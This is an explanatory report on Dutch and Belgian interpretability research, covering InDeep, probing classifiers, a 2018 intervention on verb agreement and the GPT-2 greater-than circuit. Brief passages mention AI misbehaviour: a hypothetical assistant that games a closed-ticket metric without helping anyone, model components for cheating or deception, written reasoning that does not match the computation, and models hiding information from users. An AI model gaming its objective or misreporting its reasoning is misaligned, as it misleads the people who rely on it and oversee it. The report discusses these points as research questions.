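# Dutch and Belgian interpretability researchers and the debate on catastrophic AI risk

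## Who are these researchers, and what do interpretability, alignment and catastrophic risk mean?

Interpretability is research into how a neural network arrives at its output, by studying its internal states or the influence of its inputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. An engineer can learn very little about what the network does by reading them. Much of the Dutch research grew out of linguistics and cognitive science, while computer vision played a larger part in Belgium. People who worry about disasters from advanced AI later took up the same kind of research as a possible safeguard. How the Dutch and Belgian groups relate to this safety research depends partly on who they are and partly on what a few loosely used terms mean.

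A study of speech recognition shows what interpretability looks like in practice. English speakers often say something like "greem boat" for "green boat", because the lips prepare early for the b, and listeners hardly notice. Jelle Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam, who publishes as Willem Zuidema, and his co-authors examined how a neural speech recogniser processes such sounds. Its internal states reflected the sound as spoken until the final layers, where they shifted to the intended sound. When the researchers altered those states, the results suggested that the model needed very few cues from the neighbouring sounds to make the shift.

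A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer uses an attention step to bring information from earlier positions in the text to each position, and then a small network transforms the result. In "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" starts out representing little more than that word, but some layers later it may also encode that the subject, "keys", is plural, which the model needs to continue correctly with "are" instead of "is". The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score s for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ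 exp(sⱼ). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again until it has produced a sentence, as Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes. Training uses the same task, next-token prediction, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls simple. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

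Most interpretability researchers study the vectors a network computes between input and output. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. A researcher feeds the network texts about cats, averages each neuron's activity and gets, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. These numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space, and the researcher can then check how closely the network's activity on a new text matches that direction. A probe is a small classifier that does this with weights learned from labelled examples. Looking at neurons one at a time works badly because networks seem to spread concepts over combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 together might stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". Finding a direction for "cat" also doesn't show whether the network uses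 it. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, distinguishes what a network knows from what it uses.

The meaning of "interpretability" varies between fields. Jonathan Kamp, in *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, treats it as a synonym of "explainability". His main subject is feature attribution, a family of methods that score each input token for its relevance to a particular prediction. Different methods tend to give different scores for the same prediction, which is a large part of the problem he studies. The vision researchers Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually*, use "interpretation" for finding out what a trained model has learned and "explanation" for justifying its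 individual predictions. The philosopher David Chalmers, according to The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, distinguishes the terms by audience, with explainability for end users and interpretability for researchers. The broad sense of "interpretability", which covers all of this work, fits the Dutch groups best because together they do all of it.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network and to test the result by intervention. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists as one example the work of Michael Hanna and colleagues on the greater-than operation. When the small language model GPT-2 is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it assigns most of the probability to endings above 32. Hanna's team identified the circuit, or subset of components and connections, that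 accounts for this. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the aim of mechanistic work as explaining how an entire model works. The greater-than study falls well short of that aim, since it explains one narrow skill of one small model.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company wants an assistant to resolve customers' complaints and trains it to maximise the number of closed tickets. If the assistant learns to close tickets without helping anybody, it scores very well but is misaligned. Some people hope that interpretability will help with alignment. Hyperdimensional's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes how engineers might find the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception and turn them down, but says the field is very far from being able to do this.

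Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the loss of human control over AI. One example would be a group using an AI system to design a pathogen and killing tens of millions of people with it. Existential risk is the narrower possibility of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. It would include an irreversible takeover by AI systems, even if everyone survived, but not the pandemic described above if the survivors could rebuild. Researchers can work on interpretability or alignment without holding any view about extinction.

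### InDeep and the Dutch universities

The best-documented part of the Dutch community is InDeep, a publicly funded consortium for interpreting deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) of text, speech and music. The University of Groningen's *NWA-ORC awards 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium* (2020) announced the grant in December 2020 and named Zuidema as the consortium's leader. The money came through the Dutch research council, NWO, from the Dutch Research Agenda, a national programme that divided more than 93 million euros, including 12 million from partners, among 21 consortia in that round. *InDeep*, a page by InterpretingDL, the research network behind the project, rounds the grant up to 2 million euros and mentions in-kind contributions from the partners.

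Nine principal investigators at five universities run the project. InDeep's *PhD Students* lists seven doctoral candidates.

| University | Principal investigators | Doctoral candidates and their subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam (ILLC) | Jelle Zuidema, Tom Lentz, Ashley Burgoyne | Charlotte Pouw (methods for text and audio); Marcel Vélez (how playable a piece of music is) |
| Tilburg | Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała | Hosein Mohebbi (information flow in text and speech models); Gaofei Shen (analysis and control of speech applications) |
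| Groningen | Arianna Bisazza | Gabriele Sarti (machine translation) |
| Radboud, Nijmegen | Louis ten Bosch, Iris Hendrickx | Jane Arleth dela Cruz (information extraction for disaster relief) |
| Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | Antske Fokkens | Jonathan Kamp (argument mining) |

The ILLC is the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. Most of the investigators profiled in InDeep's *Members* study language, speech or music with computers. Zuidema is a computational linguist and cognitive scientist who was publishing on neural networks for parsing sentences by 2008, well before the method was popular. In 2016, he and his students introduced the diagnostic classifier, a form of probe. Alishahi models how children acquire language. Chrupała studies language learning from speech and images, Bisazza has long worked on machine translation, and ten Bosch has a background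 in automatic speech recognition. Lentz studies the melody and rhythm of speech, and Burgoyne works on musicology. Hendrickx works on text mining and digital humanities, and Fokkens has written a good deal about research methods, including about results in computational linguistics that others could not reproduce.

Alishahi and Chrupała also helped organise the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. InDeep describes it as the first official venue for analysing and interpreting neural networks in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Chrupała helped organise the next two editions, and Mohebbi joined the organisers later.

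The partners outside the universities are mostly companies. InterpretingDL lists the telecoms firm KPN, the consultancy Deloitte, Textkernel, AIgent, Global Textware, Floodtags and Chordify, which works on music in the project. TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, also takes part. The civil society partners are Waag, which works on technology and society, and muZIEum, a museum about blindness and poor sight. The 2020 award notice also included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a foundation for open speech technology, but neither appears in the partner lists in InterpretingDL and Radboud University's *InDeep*.

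InDeep is still active but appears to be near its end. It was originally planned to run from mid-2021 to mid-2026, but Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam now lists it as active from September 2021 until 31 August 2027, which suggests an extension. Sarti was the first of its doctoral researchers to finish, in December 2025, according to InDeep's *Events*, and Kamp received his doctorate in September 2026. The consortium has scheduled a public evening of talks, discussions and demonstrations, *What if… we want to maintain control over AI?*, at the Amsterdam university library on 9 October 2026.

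Some interpretability researchers in the Netherlands are outside the consortium. Jaap Jumelet, who took his doctorate in Amsterdam with work on the inner workings of language models, is now a postdoctoral researcher in Groningen. Hanna, who worked on the greater-than study, appears in the news of another language lab at the ILLC, where Raquel Fernández supervises doctoral research. Researchers inside and outside the funded project do work together: Jumelet and Hanna taught a conference tutorial on the interpretability of transformers with Mohebbi, Alishahi and Zuidema.

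### Amsterdam's machine-learning and vision groups

The University of Amsterdam has a second community that works on neural networks, based at the Informatics Institute, with a background in computer science rather than the study of language. One example is Max Welling, a well-known machine learning researcher. Amsterdam Data Science's *Max Welling Awarded STW Perspective Grant for Deep Learning Research* reports on a consortium in which he applied deep learning to medical images, in fields such as pathology and cardiology. The institute's website also lists events from ELLIS unit Amsterdam, the local branch of a European machine learning network, including *Deep Learning Extravaganza 2026*, an afternoon of talks and posters in June.

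Most of these researchers build networks that read scans well rather than study what happens inside them, so they are better described as close to the interpretability groups than as members. Angela van Sprang and Ana Lucic are between the two groups. Both list the Informatics Institute and the ILLC as their affiliations in Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a conference abstract with co-authors from Nijmegen and from Eindhoven University of Technology. Van Sprang also spoke at a workshop that InDeep held with a quantum-technology consortium in October 2025.

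### Belgium

The Belgian community looks smaller and is certainly less documented. Belgium has several university labs interested in the subject but apparently no counterpart to InDeep, and so no joint membership list from which to count researchers.

The clearest example in Antwerp is sqIRL, the University of Antwerp's Interpretable Representation Learning lab, which says it studies the inner workings of AI systems. One of its members is José Oramas, an associate professor who completed his doctorate in 2015 at KU Leuven's centre for speech and image processing. A Belgian project from May 2020, *Multimodal Relational Interpretation for Deep Models*, has a similar background in computer vision. It aimed to develop interpretation algorithms that need less computation and produce clearer visualisations, extend them to images and text together, and evaluate them objectively. The lab's publications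 include several papers on capsule networks, an image-recognition design that groups neurons into small vectors. Its more recent work is closer to the mechanistic study of language models. Some of it concerns bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input and omit the usual nonlinear step, so that researchers can analyse the weights directly. The lab has also contributed to SimpleStories, a collection of machine-written stories simple enough for very small language models. Elsewhere in the university, David Martens leads research on explaining predictions from behavioural data, according to the University of Antwerp's *Research team* page. This is a related field that focuses more on users than on network internals.

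The relevant researchers at Leuven work in different groups, and for most of them interpretability is one interest among several. LAGoM NLP, a small lab under Miryam de Lhoneux, works mainly on multilingual language processing but has also published probing studies. In 2025 Elke Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux tested whether BERT, an older language model, uses shortcuts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A typical shortcut is to answer yes because the second sentence repeats a stretch of the first. They found none after the model's general training. The shortcuts emerged when they trained it further on this specific task, and layers near the output contributed most. A second Leuven lab, LIIR, studies language together with images and other media and has projects on explainable AI. Sien Moens of Leuven also supervises a doctoral candidate jointly with Fernández in Amsterdam,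 one of the few visible ties across the border. Tinne Tuytelaars, who works on computer vision, was one of Oramas's doctoral supervisors and later his co-author.

The main work from Ghent is one dissertation, D'Oosterlinck (2025), *Interpreting and Aligning Large Language Models*, supervised by Chris Develder and Thomas Demeester. The half on interpretability includes a benchmark called CEBaB, for which crowdworkers rewrote real restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed, for example from good service to bad, while everything else stayed the same. The difference between a classifier's output on the original and rewritten reviews shows how much that aspect actually affects the output, and an explanation method does well if it predicts this difference. The half on alignment uses the word in an everyday engineering sense. A stronger model revises a weaker model's answers (in one example it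 corrects a count of restaurants in Paris from two to three), and the weaker model is then trained on the pairs to prefer the revised version. It is unclear how much of this work continues in Ghent. Demeester's own *Short bio & research interests* describes a move beyond language processing, with health as a key application.

No group at the universities in Brussels appears to focus mainly on the internals of neural models the way sqIRL does, though individual researchers may well work on them.

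## Why do most of the groups present their work as the study of language rather than as AI safety?

Most of these researchers set out to study language or to improve language technology, and they say so. In ILLC's *Our research*, Jelle Zuidema's Amsterdam lab says that linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience inspired much of its work, and that a long-term goal is to "give back" to those fields. One way is to use AI models as a starting point for models that predict brain scans. In 2024, members of the lab found that the internal states of language models are more similar to brain activity when the models represent sentence structure accurately. The other way is to provide what the lab calls "existence proofs". For example, if a linguist doubts that a network of simple units with no built-in grammar rules could keep track of nested clauses, a trained network that does so shows that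 this is possible, although the brain may do it differently.

Nobody in these groups appears to have written that they chose linguistics over AI safety. They have written about what they wanted to find out, and their funding arrangements are partly public. Any other reasons are outsiders' guesses and deserve less trust.

### What the researchers wanted to learn

Dieuwke Hupkes, who took her doctorate under Zuidema, gives the fullest account. In *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (Hupkes, 2020), she recalls that she started in 2015 with a plan to build a parser, a program that works out the structure and meaning of sentences, that worked in a way the brain plausibly could. Her main motivation was her interest in the structure of language and how human brains represent it. She soon found that she could not adjust or understand neural networks as she could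 rule-based models, so she needed interpretability to work towards a theory of language. For a network to explain anything about human language, she argues, it must share relevant properties with the human processing system and reproduce the human behaviour in question, and researchers must be able to find out how it does this.

The early work on diagnostic classifiers had the same purpose. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) examines whether neural networks can represent phrases nested inside other phrases. The researchers trained networks on spelled-out arithmetic, because every phrase in it has one exact meaning. Given "five minus (two plus three)", a network could keep a running total and subtract each number inside the brackets as it arrives, which gives 3 after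 "two". It could also set the five aside and work out the brackets first, which gives 2 at the same point. Both methods end at 0, so the researchers distinguished them by training probes, the diagnostic classifiers, to read the intermediate value from the network's internal state. The states fitted the running total better.

Hupkes's choice of networks also reflects her interest in people. She stayed with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, although transformers had overtaken them in most applications by the time she finished. She did so partly because transformers did not exist for much of her project and partly because people also process language in sequence. Someone worried about powerful AI would have had good reason to study the most capable systems instead.

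Her results led to predictions about human readers. In one trained network, just two units stored whether a distant subject was singular or plural. A mechanism this small should fail on certain sentences in which one long-distance agreement sits inside another, and Hupkes and her colleagues began to investigate whether people also have trouble with these sentences. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Lakretz and colleagues that contributed to linguistics in this way, using language models' behaviour on complex agreement patterns to form hypotheses about human processing and then confirming them in experiments with people.

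Hupkes discusses the effects of AI on society, but writes that societal impact "was not my initial motivation". Her example is gender bias. She and her colleagues gave a network sentence openings such as "The father likes the woman because" and traced how much each noun contributed to the probability of "he" and "she". The network predicted "he" more or less by default, and "she" only when there was evidence for it. A similar imbalance could harm women if an employer used such a model to match applicants with jobs. Neither her introduction nor this discussion mentions alignment or catastrophic risk.

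Jaap Jumelet's thesis followed four years later from the same lab. His central question is whether language models have notions of grammatical structure similar to ours. He lists fairness and trustworthiness among the reasons people want interpretability, but he mainly needs it to determine what a model has learned about a particular phenomenon. One such phenomenon is structural priming. People who have just heard "The teacher gave the boy a book" are more likely to say "The chef gave the waiter a plate" than "The chef gave a plate to the waiter". Jumelet found that language models also tend to repeat a sentence structure, and that the effect is larger when the model had assigned that structure a low probability. People show the same pattern, and some psycholinguists take it as a sign that people keep learning from their prediction errors.

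Jumelet and his colleagues also tested how much evidence a learner needs. They removed all subjects with a prepositional phrase attached, such as "the keys to the cabinet", from the training text, and the resulting models still chose the right verb form after such subjects. This bears on an old dispute among linguists about how children learn rules from limited evidence. The models' preference for "big red car" over "red big car", by contrast, depended heavily on the statistics of the training data.

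Jumelet's introduction mentions alignment only as a stage of training in which developers use human feedback to stop a model from producing undesirable content and teach it to follow instructions. He does not raise catastrophic risk there or in his conclusion. In his acknowledgements, however, he complains that the commercial interests of big tech companies seem to drive progress in AI more than any concern for ethical and fair development.

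Michael Hanna started his doctorate in Amsterdam in 2022 with similar questions. According to ELLIS's *Interpreting NLP models through the lens of cognition and linguistics*, he wanted to know whether language models acquire the same linguistic knowledge as people and process language in the same way. He hoped to make models more robust and to learn how people acquire and process language. In *Fellowship Proposal*, Hanna writes that interpretability should let developers find weaknesses in models, help users trust them and teach scientists about human language. He calls linguistics "my own field of interest".

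Safety researchers would recognise some of the other questions in Hanna's proposal. He wants to know whether language models plan ahead, and how they produce written reasoning that does not match what they computed. He presents these as questions that earlier techniques struggled to answer, and does not describe either behaviour as a danger. The proposal does not mention alignment or catastrophic risk, although he was a research fellow at Anthropic when he wrote it.

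### Making the systems more useful

Part of the Dutch community is concerned more with the people who use language technology than with theories of language. InDeep sorts its applied work by what interpretability can do for these users. In "justification" tasks, it gives users meaningful feedback, for example when they search legal or medical documents. In "augmentation" tasks, researchers use it to improve a model's performance with knowledge from outside deep learning, as in machine translation or music recommendation. "Interaction" tasks let users influence the system, for example by adapting a speech recogniser to a regional accent.

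Gabriele Sarti's Groningen thesis, *From Insights to Impact* (2025), is the most thorough attempt to show that interpretability can be useful in this sense. In his summary of the thesis (2026), Sarti complains that research on the internals of language models has produced valuable insights but rarely any practical benefit for end users. He tried to change this in machine translation and tested his ideas with professional translators.

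One of Sarti's methods, PECoRe, traces how a translation system uses the sentences around the one it is translating. It first identifies words in the translation that depend on this context, and then the context words responsible. For example, if a system translates "it" into French as "elle" when the sentence calls for "il", PECoRe may show that the system linked the pronoun to the wrong noun. Sarti found errors of this kind in popular systems. He also developed ways to control the style of a translation, including one that imitates individual literary translators.

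The studies with translators give a better idea of how useful these methods are. In the first, 18 professional translators used machine translation for six very different languages. It saved them a good deal of work when the source and target languages were closely related and very little when they were not. Standard automatic scores for translation quality poorly predicted how much time the translators saved, which supports Sarti's view that researchers should test their tools on users.

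In the second study, 42 professionals corrected machine translations, some of them with highlights on words that were likely to be wrong. The highlights reduced critical errors by 15–20%, although the translators had to concentrate harder. The highlights came from software trained to find errors, the translation model's own uncertainty, or human annotators, and the source made no meaningful difference on the broad measures. This somewhat complicates Sarti's argument, because the study gives little sign that a more accurate account of the model's errors would have helped more.

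Sarti's summary does not mention alignment or catastrophic risk either. His interests have since moved closer to the most capable models. In a March 2026 talk, Sarti (2026) said he was working in David Bau's lab on tools and interfaces to help researchers apply interpretability to frontier language models.

Other researchers share his impatience with insight for its own sake. At an InDeep workshop just before Sarti's defence in December 2025, Ivan Titov, a professor in Edinburgh and Amsterdam, gave a talk called "Why Do Interpretability Research? From Frustration to Actionability". InDeep lists only the talk's title, but "actionability" has become a common term in a wider debate. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that the field lacks good evaluation criteria more than new methods, and that it should judge its findings by what people can do with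 them. Sarti and Jumelet also answered the survey for *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of how interpretability has influenced NLP.

An actionable finding could help a translator, an engineer or someone trying to prevent a disaster. On his website, Titov groups interpretability with trust, and includes work on controlling models and on whether their written reasoning reflects how they reach an answer. Safety researchers care about both subjects, but his list of interests doesn't mention alignment or catastrophic risk.

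### What the funding shows

The funding also mostly favoured the study of language. Hupkes worked on an NWO grant to a consortium called Language in Interaction, so her focus on language is unsurprising. Arianna Bisazza, one of Sarti's supervisors, has also received NWO grants to work on the interpretability of language models and on learning systems that resemble human cognition, according to Imminent, a research centre that helped to fund Sarti's thesis.

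The link between funding and framing is clearest in InDeep, a project funded by NWO. *InDeep × NMT* (Sarti and Bisazza, 2022) describes the project's aim as empowering the users of text, speech and music models. It also announces field studies with professional translators to test whether new tools would make correcting machine translations more efficient and enjoyable. InDeep funded most of Sarti's thesis, which follows this plan closely, so his focus on translators rather than dangerous AI also fulfils what the project had promised.

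InDeep's programme also includes lectures, concerts, nights in the museum and master classes for industry. At a master class for Deloitte in December 2025, Zuidema discussed how to explain a model faithfully and comprehensibly when its input or output is very long. This is a practical problem for a consultancy whose clients want to know why a system made a decision.

The funders do not seem to have dictated the questions. Researchers normally write their own grant proposals, and Zuidema's lab had studied language for years before InDeep began. Jumelet is the best test, because the ILLC gave him a fully open-ended position and he chose to study grammar. The grant also does not seem to prevent InDeep from discussing control over AI, which is the subject of its public evening in October 2026.

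### What outsiders can infer

Nobody outside the groups appears to have published an analysis of why they frame their work this way, but their circumstances make some explanations more plausible than others.

Timing probably explains a lot. In 2016, the Amsterdam lab was studying networks that could do sums with brackets. Jumelet recalls that the models he worked with around 2018 were over a thousand times smaller than those behind ChatGPT, and that interpretability was a small niche within NLP. There was plenty to wonder about in how such models handled grammar, and little reason to worry about losing control of AI. This explains how the language framing began, but not why Jumelet kept it until 2024, by which time he was calling interpretability one of the hottest topics in AI.

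Teaching probably helped to sustain the focus on language. Jumelet had learned formal theories of grammar as a student in Utrecht and wanted to connect them with deep learning. He found a way when Hupkes discussed a paper by Linzen and colleagues in one of his courses in Amsterdam. She and Zuidema guided him through the final year of his master's degree, and Zuidema then supervised his doctorate. Jonathan Kamp of the Vrije Universiteit came to the field from a similar direction, with a background in Spanish, intercultural communication and linguistics. But academic training can't be the whole explanation, since Hupkes first studied physics. She writes that language had interested her since childhood.

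A more cynical guess is that work on language was better for a career. The European Association for Machine Translation (EAMT) gave Sarti its best thesis award for 2025, which is some evidence that the field rewards such work. But Jumelet thanks Zuidema for encouraging him to take on challenging topics that reviewers did not always appreciate, which suggests that he did not choose his topics for ease of publication.

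The theses offer no evidence that these researchers consider catastrophic risk exaggerated. Somebody who leaves human extinction out of a thesis on grammar may think it unlikely, worry about it a great deal in private, or consider it a different subject.

### Do linguistic questions matter if advanced AI is dangerous?

Somebody who believes that advanced AI could kill a very large number of people, and that interpretability could help prevent this, may find linguistic interpretability fascinating and still think its researchers should work on something else. Relatively few people know how to study the inside of a language model, and a doctoral candidate who spends four years on adjective order can't spend them finding out whether models hide information from their users.

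One reply is that basic understanding of models is useful for every purpose. A probe works in much the same way whether researchers look for plural subjects or for statements the model represents as false. Hupkes wrote in her thesis that diagnostic classification had already become part of the standard toolkit, and that other researchers had applied it to BERT and to translation systems. This wide use would have been hard to predict from a study of bracketed sums.

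A version of this reply came up at a workshop on actionability, according to *is interpretability for control or for science*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In a discussion of how the field could better show its usefulness, one panellist joked that anyone who did not believe in scientific understanding should "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, but every panellist then admitted that the matter was more complicated.

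Some of the Dutch research on language is also relevant to AI safety. The best example is Jumelet's work on faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model actually did. He trained models on small artificial languages until they were almost perfect. Because he knew the rules, he could check whether an explanation method recovered them. Safety researchers need checks like this, since a convincing but false explanation of a dangerous model could be worse than none. Jumelet leaves open whether a method that works on a toy language will also be faithful on natural language.

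Other results are much less useful for safety. Hupkes and her colleagues developed generalised contextual decomposition, a technique for recurrent networks that tracks how much each input word contributes to a prediction. She warned that it would be substantially harder to adapt to transformers, the architecture most current models use. The discovery that two units in one recurrent network store grammatical number is valuable to linguists but of very little use to safety researchers.

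If safety research gains a lot from linguistic work anyway, the world loses little when a linguist keeps studying language, but if it gains little, the objection is strong for anyone who takes the danger seriously and believes that interpretability can reduce it. Many people doubt that it can. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that researchers in the field are used to scepticism and even dismissal, although the number of success stories is rising fast.

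Expertise also matters. An expert on sentence structure knows what a correct analysis of a sentence looks like, so she can tell when an explanation method gets it wrong. She may contribute more to safety by testing methods this way than by studying deception as a beginner.

No one in the Dutch or Belgian groups appears to have made the objection in print or answered it directly. Sarti comes closest to making it, because he also thinks that insight is not enough, but he measures success by what translators gain. Hupkes comes closest to answering it. In her ILLC profile as a doctoral candidate, she hoped to learn "what makes natural language what it is" and then use this knowledge to improve computer models of language. In his proposal, Hanna similarly expects the same research to help developers, users and linguists. Hupkes and Hanna both believe that understanding a model can serve more than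 one purpose, but neither argues that linguistic questions would still deserve the same attention if advanced AI turned out to be dangerous.

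## Do the linguistic and the safety traditions use the same methods?

The two traditions largely use the same methods. Researchers in both train probes on a model's internal states, change those states to see what happens to the output, and look for the few components that account for a behaviour. Amsterdam researchers were doing some of this before the safety tradition turned to language models in 2021. People worried about advanced AI developed other techniques, which researchers with linguistic questions then adopted. Because Michael Hanna has worked in both traditions, much of the exchange is visible in his papers.

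### What a probe can show

Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, introduced the Amsterdam lab's version of the probe to study networks that do spelled-out sums. Such a network keeps a hidden state h, in this case a list of 15 numbers, and updates it after every word. The researchers froze the network and trained a separate linear model to predict the running total v from that state:

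v = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in h. The formula multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a subject is plural, a common choice is to turn the same sum into a probability:

p(plural) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training the probe changes only w and b. The researchers kept the probe this simple so that it would read out information already in the state. A more powerful classifier might have computed the sum itself.

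Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true running totals. The correlation was 0.52 for the values the network would need if it worked out the brackets first. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, the longer version of the study, takes high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the information the probe predicts.

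A probe alone doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and that the model's own task plays no part in training the probe. Suppose the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" encodes that "keys" is plural, and a probe reads this off correctly every time. The model may still arrive at "are" through some cruder cue, and the probe would score just as well as if the model had used the encoded plural.

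There is some evidence of this gap between having information and using it. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports on a network that was trained to restore missing word endings in Basque and then probed for grammatical properties. The network's state largely encoded the information needed for the right ending even when the network predicted a wrong one.

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Belinkov describes a check for this that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They trained a second probe on words with random labels, so that it could succeed only by memorising. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success may have little to do with the model. Linear probes usually did much better on this check than complicated ones, which supports the Amsterdam lab's early choice.

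Researchers with ties to the Netherlands helped make probing more careful. Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg, with Bertrand Higy, were among those who compared probes on trained networks with probes on randomised ones, which also contain a good deal of readable information. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to extract a property, as well as its accuracy. These checks make a probe's result more trustworthy, but researchers can only show that the model uses the information by changing the model's state.

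### The 2018 intervention

In *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), three students at the University of Amsterdam worked with Dieuwke Hupkes and Jelle Zuidema to study subject-verb agreement in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that has a memory cell alongside its hidden state. Sentences are hard for such a network when other nouns come between the subject and the verb, especially if those nouns differ from the subject in number.

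The researchers first used probes to find where the network went wrong. They compared sentences where it gave the correct verb form a higher probability with sentences where it gave the wrong form a higher probability. In the second group, the information about grammatical number was often already wrong at the subject, several words before the verb. Once the network had processed an intervening noun of the other number, the probes did worse than chance. This suggested that the subject was the right place to intervene.

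One of their examples is "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". The subject, "estimate", is singular, so "suggest" would be wrong. The program reads as far as "estimate" and stops. Probes trained on the hidden states and memory cells then predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. The researchers compare each prediction with the correct answer and calculate the gradient of the error E, meaning how much E would rise or fall if each number in the state changed slightly. They then move the state a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

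h_new = h − η · ∂E/∂h

The step size η was 0.5. For a probe that outputs a probability p, with the usual error measure (cross-entropy), the gradient is (p − y)w, where w is the probe's weight vector and y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. Suppose the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.6 after the singular noun "estimate". Then p − y is 0.6, and the researchers subtract 0.5 × 0.6w = 0.3w from the hidden state. The state therefore moves along the same weight vector that the probe uses to detect grammatical number.

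The program then reads the rest of the sentence from the altered state. Before the intervention, the network's score was −5.753 for "suggests" and −5.698 for "suggest", so the wrong form scored slightly higher. Afterwards, the scores were −5.691 for "suggests" and −6.436 for "suggest". The study labels these scores as perplexities, but perplexities can't be negative, and the scores look like logarithms of probabilities. If they are natural logarithms, "suggests" went from slightly less likely than "suggest" to about twice as likely. The scores of the words in between hardly changed.

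The intervention raised the network's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on a set of difficult sentences from an earlier study by Gulordava and colleagues, removing about a third of the errors. The earlier study also included nonsense versions of these sentences, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type. On these, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, about a sixth fewer errors.

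This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because the output changed in the way the researchers had predicted. But the correction isn't a practical way to improve a language model, since someone has to supply the probe with the right answer. Most of the errors remained, either because the probes had found only part of what determines the verb or because a single small step was too weak to fix them.

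### The greater-than circuit

The 2018 intervention showed that information in the state affects the verb, but not which parts of the network put it there or what later parts do with it. Circuit researchers try to answer those questions. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traces how a small language model completes a span of years.

The study came directly out of the safety tradition. Hanna, then a doctoral candidate at the ILLC, and Ollie Liu of the University of Southern California carried it out in REMIX, a programme run by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Alexandre Variengien supervised it during an internship at Redwood. In the acknowledgements, the researchers credit REMIX with many of the ideas, techniques and collaborations behind the study, and Redwood with providing computing power and travel money after the programme. They also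 thank the language-processing groups in Amsterdam and at the Technion in Israel for comments.

The model had to continue sentences like the one about the war that began in 1732, where a sensible ending is any two-digit number above 32. To measure how well GPT-2 small does this, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the years above the start year and subtracted the probabilities of the rest:

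probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > 32 − Σ p(y) for y ≤ 32

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences with different nouns and years, on a scale from −100% (always choosing an invalid year) to 100% (always choosing a valid one).

The researchers then used path patching, a technique from earlier circuit research by Wang and colleagues. They prepared a second version of each sentence in which the start year ended in 01, for example "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Nearly every end year is valid in this version, so a component that reads 01 should not favor years above 32. The researchers ran GPT-2 on the 1732 sentence but replaced the values along one chosen path with those from the 1701 sentence. If the probability difference fell, that path had contributed to it.

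They started at the output and worked backwards. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the result. Patching the direct paths to the output singled out the MLPs in the last four layers. An MLP can't access earlier words, so it must get the start year from another component. Patching the paths into these MLPs led the researchers to seven attention heads. These heads attend to the 32 and pass it on to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs raise the probability of larger numbers. None of the neurons they examined in these MLPs does the comparison alone, but ten of them together produce a rough version of it.

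To test the circuit, the researchers fed values from the 1701 sentences to everything outside it. The probability difference was still 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original performance. When they instead fed the 1701 values only to the circuit, the difference dropped to −36.6%. Seven of 144 heads and four of 12 MLPs therefore account for most of the model's performance on this task.

The circuit GPT-2 uses to predict larger numbers doesn't amount to a general understanding of numbers. For a sentence such as "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the right answer is a number smaller than 32, but GPT-2 uses the same circuit and predicts a larger one. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

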